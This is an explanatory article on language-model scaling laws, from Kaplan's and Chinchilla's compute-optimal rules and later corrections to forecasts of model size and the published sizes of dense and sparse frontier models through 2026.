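# Forecasts of AI model size and the shift to overtrained and sparse models

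## What is a parameter count, and how did scaling laws tie it to computing power?

The parameter count of an AI model is the number of adjustable values in its neural network, and for some years it was the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. By early 2022 the largest language model of the same general kind had 530 billion. Many forecasts of that period assumed that leading models would keep gaining parameters, and some forecasters used the count to predict when advanced AI would arrive. From 2023 developers instead trained smaller models on more text and built models that use only part of their parameters at a time. Whether this shift undermined a given forecast depends on how model size, data and computing power are related, and researchers revised their account of that relationship in 2022.

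### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through many layers of multiplication and addition. The parameters are the numbers the network multiplies by. They start out random, and training on a very large amount of text gradually adjusts them to give better predictions. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

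Researchers measure the quality of a model's predictions by its loss. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contains two rules of thumb that recur in this field, both derived by counting operations. One is for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference on a model with N parameters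 therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, or about 350 billion for GPT-3.

Training needs the same forward pass plus a backward one, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. Together they make 6N per token, and over D tokens the training compute C is

C = 6ND.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, mainly comparing each token with the earlier ones in its context, which takes more computation when contexts are long. This omission makes little difference for ordinary training runs. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, a fuller count ranged from 1% below to 10% above 6ND.

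All of this holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, called experts. Its total parameter count is therefore larger than its active count, which is the number of parameters it uses for one token. For a sparse model, the two rules use the active count.

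### Kaplan's law: spend it on size

Under C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. The split with the lowest loss lies between these extremes and is called compute-optimal.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looked for that split by training Transformers (the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along power laws, and formulas fitted in this way are called scaling laws. When data was plentiful, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. Whether the network was deep or wide made little difference.

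"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". It found that the best parameter count N for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.73, while the best number of training tokens D grows as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times the data. The paper's explanation was that large models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so it is more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before it has finished improving.

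Developers accordingly increased the size of the largest dense models between 2020 and early 2022, from 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 to 280 billion in Gopher, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, and 530 billion in Megatron-Turing NLG. They trained all three on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla: grow both together

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied the same question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* with a larger set of experiments. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third,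 they fit a single formula to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents on model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

The optimal number of parameters grows with the square root of computing power, and so does the optimal number of training tokens, so the ratio between them stays constant at about 20 tokens per parameter. The optimum is 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 21 trillion for a model of 1 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By these estimates, a model of its size should have been trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, more than twelve times the actual number.

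The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is worth taking apart, because much later work builds on it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens, so these terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to experimental results.

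To find the best split for a budget C, replace D by C/(6N), so that L depends on N alone. A larger N now lowers the size penalty and raises the data penalty, because it leaves fewer tokens. At the lowest point the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

D is then (C/6)/N, which grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The exponents on size and data therefore depend only on the ratio of α to β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget. If β is smaller than α, the data penalty fades more slowly than the size penalty, so extra compute should go mostly into data. If β is larger, it should go mostly into size.

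### The test against Gopher

Gopher offered a direct test. It had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and for its budget, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the three methods put the best size somewhere between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues took the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (By the 6ND rule Gopher comes to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla to 5.9 × 10^23, so "equal compute" is approximate.)

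Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored higher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broader collection, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on all but one of the common-sense tests. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had on average expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

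Some of the margin has other causes. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and the team's test on a 680-million-parameter model showed that these changes help by themselves. Chinchilla also had four times as much training text, which was therefore more likely to include test passages. Only two models were trained at this scale, with no sizes in between. Still, if Kaplan's advice were right, a model a quarter of the size should have done clearly worse, and Chinchilla did clearly better. A smaller comparison gave the same result. At 10^21 FLOP, the team trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters, near the size Kaplan's law gives, and one of 2.80 billion, near the size their own law gives, and the smaller model had the lower loss.

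### Why the two laws disagreed

For two years the only published explanation was Hoffmann's guess about the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warmup and then lower it over the rest of the run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had decayed much and gave worse results than they could have.

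Two papers tested this guess in 2024 and found little support for it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's total, but half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula over Kaplan's range of sizes and counted parameters in Kaplan's way, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Chinchilla's law therefore gives roughly Kaplan's result for small models when embeddings are left out. Pearce and Song's own training runs, on five tiny models, gave 0.49 with all parameters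 counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 900 training runs on two text collections. The researchers reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, and the exponent fell as they did so.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
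|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, rebuilt | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer, which turns the network's last list of numbers into probabilities for the next token, matters because, like the embeddings, it accounts for a large part of a small model's computation. Kaplan's warmup was also too long for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than an entire efficient run for the smallest ones. Those models needed extra tokens just to get out of the warmup, which inflated the data requirement at low budgets and made it appear to grow slowly afterwards. The batch size (the amount of text used for each update) was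 also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. The decay, which Hoffmann suspected, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up matches Chinchilla without any decay.

The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's team measured 0.88 in their raw data, then lowered it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues fixed only the tuning, and not the other two faults, they got 0.72.

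The two papers differ on how many faults produced the exponent of 0.73, and neither is based on large models. The largest in Porian's set had 901 million parameters. But both find that these faults all affect small models most and fade with scale, so any forecast that extrapolated the exponent to trillions of parameters was extending the steep part of a curve that flattens at larger scales.

### Repairs to Chinchilla's own numbers

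The Chinchilla paper also had an error. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods and with the model the team trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI pointed this out in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Because the original data were not public, they recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula.

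| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent on model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

With the new constants, the formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the paper's other results. The old fit was wrong because the software averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made it stop searching too early. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding in the printed constants added to the error. The early stop also explains why the original interval for the exponent was strangely narrow. It ran from 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing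 Vector Figures* (2026) also recovered data from the published figures and put the exponent at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the Epoch result.

The corrected constants give Gopher a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, compared with 0.081 and 0.075 for Chinchilla. Gopher's compute was spent on reducing the size penalty, which was already small, instead of the large data penalty.

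Another doubt concerned the parameter counts used in the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper with those calculated from its description of each network. The two differed for all 50 models, by as much as 15.2%. Refitting the formula under three readings of the counts kept the best ratio of training tokens to parameters near 20 each time. The researchers then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the ratio but left it just as stable across compute budgets. Adding a constant to each count, or widening the gap between small and large models, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Embeddings add a roughly constant number of parameters to each model, so this result is consistent with the diagnosis of Kaplan's error.

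Twenty tokens per parameter is a good round number for dense models on ordinary text, but it is probably not exact for any particular dataset. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on the Pile, a public text collection that DeepMind had not trained on. Porian and colleagues cite two teams with somewhat different results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 on one dataset, which it attributed to better text, and another group's fit favoured more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's. A better formula may also replace Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula ties size and data together. In one of its comparisons, the error on models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though far outside the fitted range the two were nearly level. The figure of 20 is also meant only to give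 the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may deliberately train a smaller one well past 20 tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run.

### One budget under both laws

A training budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3's, shows how much the two laws differ.

Under Kaplan's exponent, model size grows by a factor of 1,587^0.73, or about 217. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that gives 38 trillion. Dividing the compute budget by 6N, where N is the parameter count, gives 2.2 trillion training tokens, or about one for every 17 parameters.

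Under the 20-to-1 rule, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². N is therefore the square root of C/120, which is 2.04 trillion parameters, and D is 20 times that, or 41 trillion tokens. The table also shows the results of the fitted formula before and after its correction.

| Rule, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's exponent, starting from GPT-3 | 38 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.06 |
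| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 20 |
| Formula with Besiroglu's constants | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 16 |
| Formula with Hoffmann's original constants | 0.9 trillion | 94 trillion | 106 |

The 38 trillion figure depends on the starting point. GPT-3 was smaller than Kaplan's law advised for its budget, and the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published would give roughly 70 to 110 trillion, depending on how one allows for batch size. They would not have vouched for either estimate, because their laws for compute and data contradict each other at large enough budgets. They expected their predictions to fail at or before roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and the budget here is almost 600 times larger than that. Chinchilla's rule also needs a long extrapolation. The largest of the nine fixed budgets behind it was 3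 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/170,000 of the budget here, and even Chinchilla, which the team trained afterwards as a test, used only about 1/850 of it. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs of a bend in their data that would make the best models smaller than the rule predicts.

The choice of scaling law changes the compute needed to run the model by the same factor as it changes the model's size. At 2N FLOP per token, the 38-trillion-parameter model needs 76 trillion FLOP for each token it produces, and the 2-trillion-parameter model needs 4 trillion. The gap was much narrower at GPT-3's compute budget, where the 20-to-1 rule gives 51 billion parameters and OpenAI chose 175 billion. The ratio between the two sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute.

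## How large were models expected to become?

The largest language models grew so quickly between 2018 and 2020 that almost any extrapolation gave enormous sizes. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, about 1,500 times as many. That is a factor of about 40 a year. Kaplan's law implied that developers should put most of any new compute into model size, which gave forecasters a reason to expect this growth to continue.

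The yearly growth factor depends heavily on which models one compares. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, released three months earlier, and no later dense model repeated that jump.

| Interval | Growth in parameters | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) to Turing-NLG (February 2020) | 147 times | 20 |
| GPT-1 (June 2018) to GPT-3 (May 2020) | 1,500 times | 40 |
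| GPT-3 (May 2020) to Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) | 3 times | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023), estimated | 10 times | 2.3 |

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, so the GPT-4 row uses an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion, as does Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. The estimate is also a total for what is probably a sparse model, while the other rows compare dense models. Erdil points out that if models had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by late 2024. If they had kept growing at the pace of 2018 to 2020, GPT-4 would have had about 5 quadrillion. The boldest forecasts date from 2020 and 2021, when forecasters had only the data in the two upper rows.

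### Figures from chip makers

The best-known forecast came from NVIDIA (2021), which sells hardware for AI models. In the keynote at its developer conference that April, chief executive Jensen Huang said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. The accompanying slide reads "100 trillion parameters models by 2023". Its chart runs from ELMo, an early 2018 language model with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3, and a line between those two does give a doubling time of about two and a half months.

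Huang's date implies that models would grow six- to eightfold a year after GPT-3, which is slower than that trend. At the trend's doubling time, they would have reached 100 trillion parameters in the spring of 2022 and about 26 quadrillion by the end of 2023. Huang gave no reason for choosing that particular rate. He may have had the brain in mind, because he went on to mention, as "a very loose comparison", that it has about 125 trillion synapses.

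He then announced Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training such models. He added that even with Megatron, training a model with one trillion parameters would take three to four months on Selene, the company's own supercomputer, so the world would need many more of NVIDIA's machines. Training a dense model 100 times as large on the same amount of text requires 100 times the compute, or 25 to 33 years on Selene by his figures. Selene consists of four NVIDIA systems called SuperPODs, so finishing in three to four months would take 400 of them. At $60 million each, the top price Huang quoted, they would cost $24 billion.

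Four months later, Cerebras, a start-up that makes very large chips, announced a similar number. It said a cluster of 192 of its machines could support networks with 120 trillion parameters, based on the cluster's memory and wiring. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, called this "brain-scale" in VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021). In Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021), Feldman said that Cerebras had tested the design with synthetic parameters and that no model of that size existed yet.

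In the same interview Feldman made a claim that spread much more widely: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years. The claim was second-hand, and Feldman's company, Cerebras, hoped to sell machines for training large language models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an investor in Cerebras, but his comments to Knight were more cautious. He thought much more progress was possible on existing hardware, and he was optimistic but not sure that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would be smarter.

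*GPT-4*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, traces the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters to Knight's article. The writer accepts part of the blame, having stated the figure as fact in the headline of a September 2021 piece that the essay now calls outdated. Altman reportedly contradicted the figure at an online meetup soon after that piece appeared. A participant in *GPT-4 specs 1 trillion parameters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, looked for a transcript or recording of his remarks and found neither.

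That discussion was about a 2023 press report that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. One participant applied scaling laws to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and arrived at 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Applying the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to Epoch's figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP gives a similar result, a dense model of about 410 billion parameters. If GPT-4 is sparse, as most outside estimates have it, this method can at most estimate the number of active parameters, not the total.

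### The Metaculus questions

The forecasts with the clearest terms come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events. In February 2020, when the largest dense language model had 17 billion parameters, Barnett (2020) posted the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The community of 203 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline.

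No language model of that size was in use or had been announced in March 2022, so this result supports the forecasts of huge models less than it appears to. Metaculus's published result gives the date but not the name of the model. Two research systems fit the size and timing.

*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes software for training recommenders with up to 100 trillion parameters. Recommenders are models that pick the videos or advertisements a person sees. Each has a table with a row of numbers for every user, video or other item, and looks up only the few rows it needs for each prediction. Every number in the table counts as a parameter. In the largest test, the table had about 780 billion rows of 128 numbers each. The neural network that did the computing had 12 million parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-1.

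Nobody had 780 billion items to recommend, so the researchers, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, added random identifiers to a public advertising dataset that needs a table of 540 million parameters. To test capacity, they measured how many training examples per second the system could process using 64 graphics chips and a group of machines with very large memories. They did not measure the quality of the predictions. The largest model they trained on real data had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its network.

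The other candidate is BaGuaLu, a Chinese system for training mixture-of-experts models on a Sunway supercomputer. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reports that the system can train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at high speed and "has the capability to train" models of 174 trillion. The team presented it on 5 April 2022, eight days after Metaculus resolved the question, so BaGuaLu is the closer match in time. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain-scale AI model* reports that the researchers trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but The Decoder's *Artificial intelligence China researches brain-scale AI* reports that they trained one with 1.93 trillion and showed that the larger sizes were possible. The paper's wording fits The Decoder's account better.

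A forecaster who answered Yes in 2020 because GPT-style models were growing was right for the wrong reason, regardless of which system made the answer Yes. The forecast allowed for sparse models and lookup tables, which can gain parameters with hardly any extra computation per prediction.

In January 2023 Metaculus opened a narrower question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), which covered models trained before 2026. The restriction to dense models made a large difference to the forecasts. The community gave a 28% chance with 35 forecasters, 24% with 54, and 15% with 70 in late 2025. When the question closed on 1 January 2026, no developer had announced a dense model even a tenth of that size. Unless a secret one comes to light, the answer is No. A 15% chance was too high with about two months left, and probably means that few forecasters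 were still updating.

A forecast that specifies a dense model is still open to dispute, because a developer can train a model of any size well or badly. By the 6ND rule, training a dense model of 100 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 got, takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 570 times GPT-3's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 2 quadrillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 4 million times GPT-3's compute. Training it on only a million tokens would take about 1/500 of GPT-3's compute and produce a useless model. Even that model would need 200 terabytes to store its parameters at two bytes each, the combined memory of 2,500 of the best chips NVIDIA sold in 2021. A forecast of size therefore means little unless it also sets a standard of performance, or at least a minimum amount of training.

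This problem came up in the play-money market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025?* One participant asked whether merging 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into a mixture-of-experts model that uses two copies at a time, then training it a little more, would count. The answer was yes, provided the total reached 100 trillion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the total would be 98 trillion, so the model would need another 29 copies. Each token would have passed through about 140 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3 has.

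Another Metaculus question, *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020), covers models trained before 2030. It opened a week after GPT-3's paper came out, and in several stored versions the median stays near 1 quadrillion parameters, ranging from 0.93 to 1.44 quadrillion. Reaching that from GPT-3 would require models to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and far below that of 2018 to 2020. But the question covers any machine learning model. One version gives a range of 190 trillion to 7 quadrillion, and the lower figure is barely above the 174 trillion claimed for BaGuaLu. Forecasters who accept BaGuaLu as a starting point need only a further sixfold increase to reach the median. The median is therefore poor evidence of how large forecasters expect useful language models to become.

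The remaining question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (Beck, 2022), opened in December 2022, less than three months before GPT-4's release. Metaculus closed it as ambiguous in January 2025 because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size. The community's final forecast was 1,765 billion parameters, almost exactly the unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion, but the agreement does not confirm either number. The estimate had circulated widely since mid-2023, and forecasters could revise their answers until the end of 2024, so most of them had probably just adopted it.

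### Forecasters who expected less

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario published in August 2021, predicted smaller models than the trillions of parameters some others expected. In the scenario, the leading models of 2022 are about the size of GPT-3 but are trained on images, video and better data. The largest models reach about half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024 because companies spend their money refining the models they have. Kokotajlo put the largest training run up to that point in the scenario at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

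If that run belongs to the half-trillion model, the 6ND rule gives about 17 trillion training tokens, or 33 per parameter. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a ratio slightly above Chinchilla's, more than half a year before Hoffmann and colleagues published theirs. His reasoning differed from theirs, since in his scenario growth stalls because of the cost of training and the supply of chips. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters in total, his forecast of half a trillion was too low by a factor of 3.6, while the chip makers' 100 trillion was too high by a factor of 56.

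*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, a 2022 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, covers models since 1950 and found that their size had not grown steadily. Language models grew faster than ever after 2018, but since 2020 many had been below 20 billion parameters, many above 70 billion and few in between. The researchers favoured two explanations for this gap, without much confidence that these were the main ones. One is that beyond about 20 billion parameters developers need different methods of spreading a model over many chips, which makes medium sizes poor value. The other is that GPT-3 was so much larger than its predecessors that anyone who wanted to beat it started from its size. The paper does not predict an end to growth. But if the second explanation is right, the cluster of very large models in 2021 and 2022 was partly a reaction to one company's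 decision, and so is weaker evidence of a lasting trend than the number of models suggests.

The Chinchilla result changed expectations more than any of these arguments. *Scaling AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that models with a trillion parameters had seemed "just around the corner" until then, and that the best models afterwards often had fewer parameters than those of earlier years. The remark about a trillion parameters must refer to dense models, since Google's sparse Switch Transformer already had 1.6 trillion in January 2021.

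Altman made the change of view public in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. He said at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the era of ever larger models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways, as Knight reported in *OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* (2023). He compared the attention to parameter counts with the race among chip makers in the 1990s and 2000s to advertise the highest clock speed, though he acknowledged that parameter counts might still rise. Unlike the outside forecasters, he knew how large GPT-4 was and what it had cost to train, but he gave no figures.

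## How large did frontier models actually become from 2023 to 2026?

The leading language models probably became several times smaller than GPT-4 during 2023 and 2024. From 2025 the largest ones grew again, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about one and a half times the unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is about 3% of the 100 trillion that NVIDIA's chief executive had expected by 2023.

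The growth in model size since 2025 is better documented than the earlier decline. It appears in published parameter counts for open-weight models, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. The evidence for the decline is mostly outside estimates, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their main models secret.

### Published sizes

| Model | Developer | Release of the parameters | Total | Active |
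|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | 1 trillion | – |

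The counts for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot AI's technical report, as summarised by the blog Cyborgoat (2025). Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token passes through 16 of its 896 specialised experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists two more experts that all tokens share. The largest Chinese models until then were DeepSeek V4 Pro and the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* adds that MiniMax, a competitor, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters.

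Some developers were not trying to set a size record. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a model close in size to Kimi K2, which was more than a year older.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and promised to release its parameters by 4 November. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its size as 3 trillion parameters, but Moonshot called it only a "3T-class" model, a label it had already used for K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as an upgrade of K3 with much more computing in post-training, the stage that follows the main training run on text, so the two models probably have the same number of parameters.

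Total and active parameter counts moved in opposite directions after 2024. From Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, the total grew 6.9-fold in two years, or about 2.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the estimated pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The active count fell by three quarters over the same period. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, Llama uses 810 billion FLOP per token and K3 uses 208 billion. K3 also uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

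Most of that fall came from the switch to sparse designs. Within those designs, the number of active parameters has started to rise. From K2 to K3, it grew 3.25-fold in a year, while the total number of parameters grew 2.7-fold.

Part of the growth in open-weight models was catching up with closed ones. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, it took more than three years for an open-weight model to exceed its size. The largest open-weight model was not always the best. Erdil noted that in December 2024 the two open-weight models rated highest on an index combining many benchmarks were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense and smaller than GPT-3, and both did better overall than the original GPT-4.

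### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), a press release from a technology research firm, puts the growth of the largest models at only around 5% a year since 2021, after more than hundredfold growth between 2019 and 2021. At 5% a year, models would grow about 28% in five years, whereas the largest open-weight models grew nearly sevenfold in two.

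The press release does not name the models behind the figure, but the choice of starting point can account for the difference.

| From | To | Growth in total parameters | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | none | 0% |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.75 times | 11% |
| GPT-4, estimated (March 2023) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.6 times | 14% |
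| Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 times | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 6.9 times | 163% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is no larger than Google's sparse Switch Transformer, which is five years older. Comparing the two would therefore have shown no growth when Omdia published its 5% growth rate in May 2026, two months before Kimi K3 came out. That rate is plausible if Omdia's series starts with sparse models like Switch Transformer, but it is hard to reproduce from dense models of 2021 and early 2022 such as Megatron-Turing NLG.

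If this reading is right, Omdia's figure is compatible with the published sizes, but a single average since 2021 does not show the fall and recovery within that period. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell linked much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as other software, because tools can do some of the model's work. Agents may explain part of the recent pattern, but they cannot explain slow growth from 2021 on because they came into wide use only years later.

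Omdia also found that small models have grown rapidly. The models developers call "small" used to have around 100 million parameters, and now they increasingly have 7 to 14 billion.

### Estimating size from price and speed

Outsiders have to infer the size of closed models from what they can observe. Erdil used the price and speed at which companies sell a model's output. To produce a token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory and calculate with each of them, so a larger model is slower or needs more chips. Serving many users at once lets them share each read of the parameters, which lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer. Each model size therefore has its own trade-off between speed and cost. If a company sells output faster and more cheaply than a given size allows, its model must be smaller than that.

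Erdil compared these figures from late 2024:

| Model | Output tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

He assumed that an hour on an H200, one of NVIDIA's best chips at the time, costs $3. To earn that back from output alone at $10 per million tokens, OpenAI would have to generate at least 300,000 tokens an hour on each chip, or 83 per second. At GPT-4's price, 14 tokens per second would be enough.

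Epoch AI's internal model of serving costs estimated the trade-off between speed and price for GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down versions of it. The results implied that OpenAI would need a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size to sell GPT-4o at its actual speed and price with some profit. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion. Erdil estimated around 200 billion and said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

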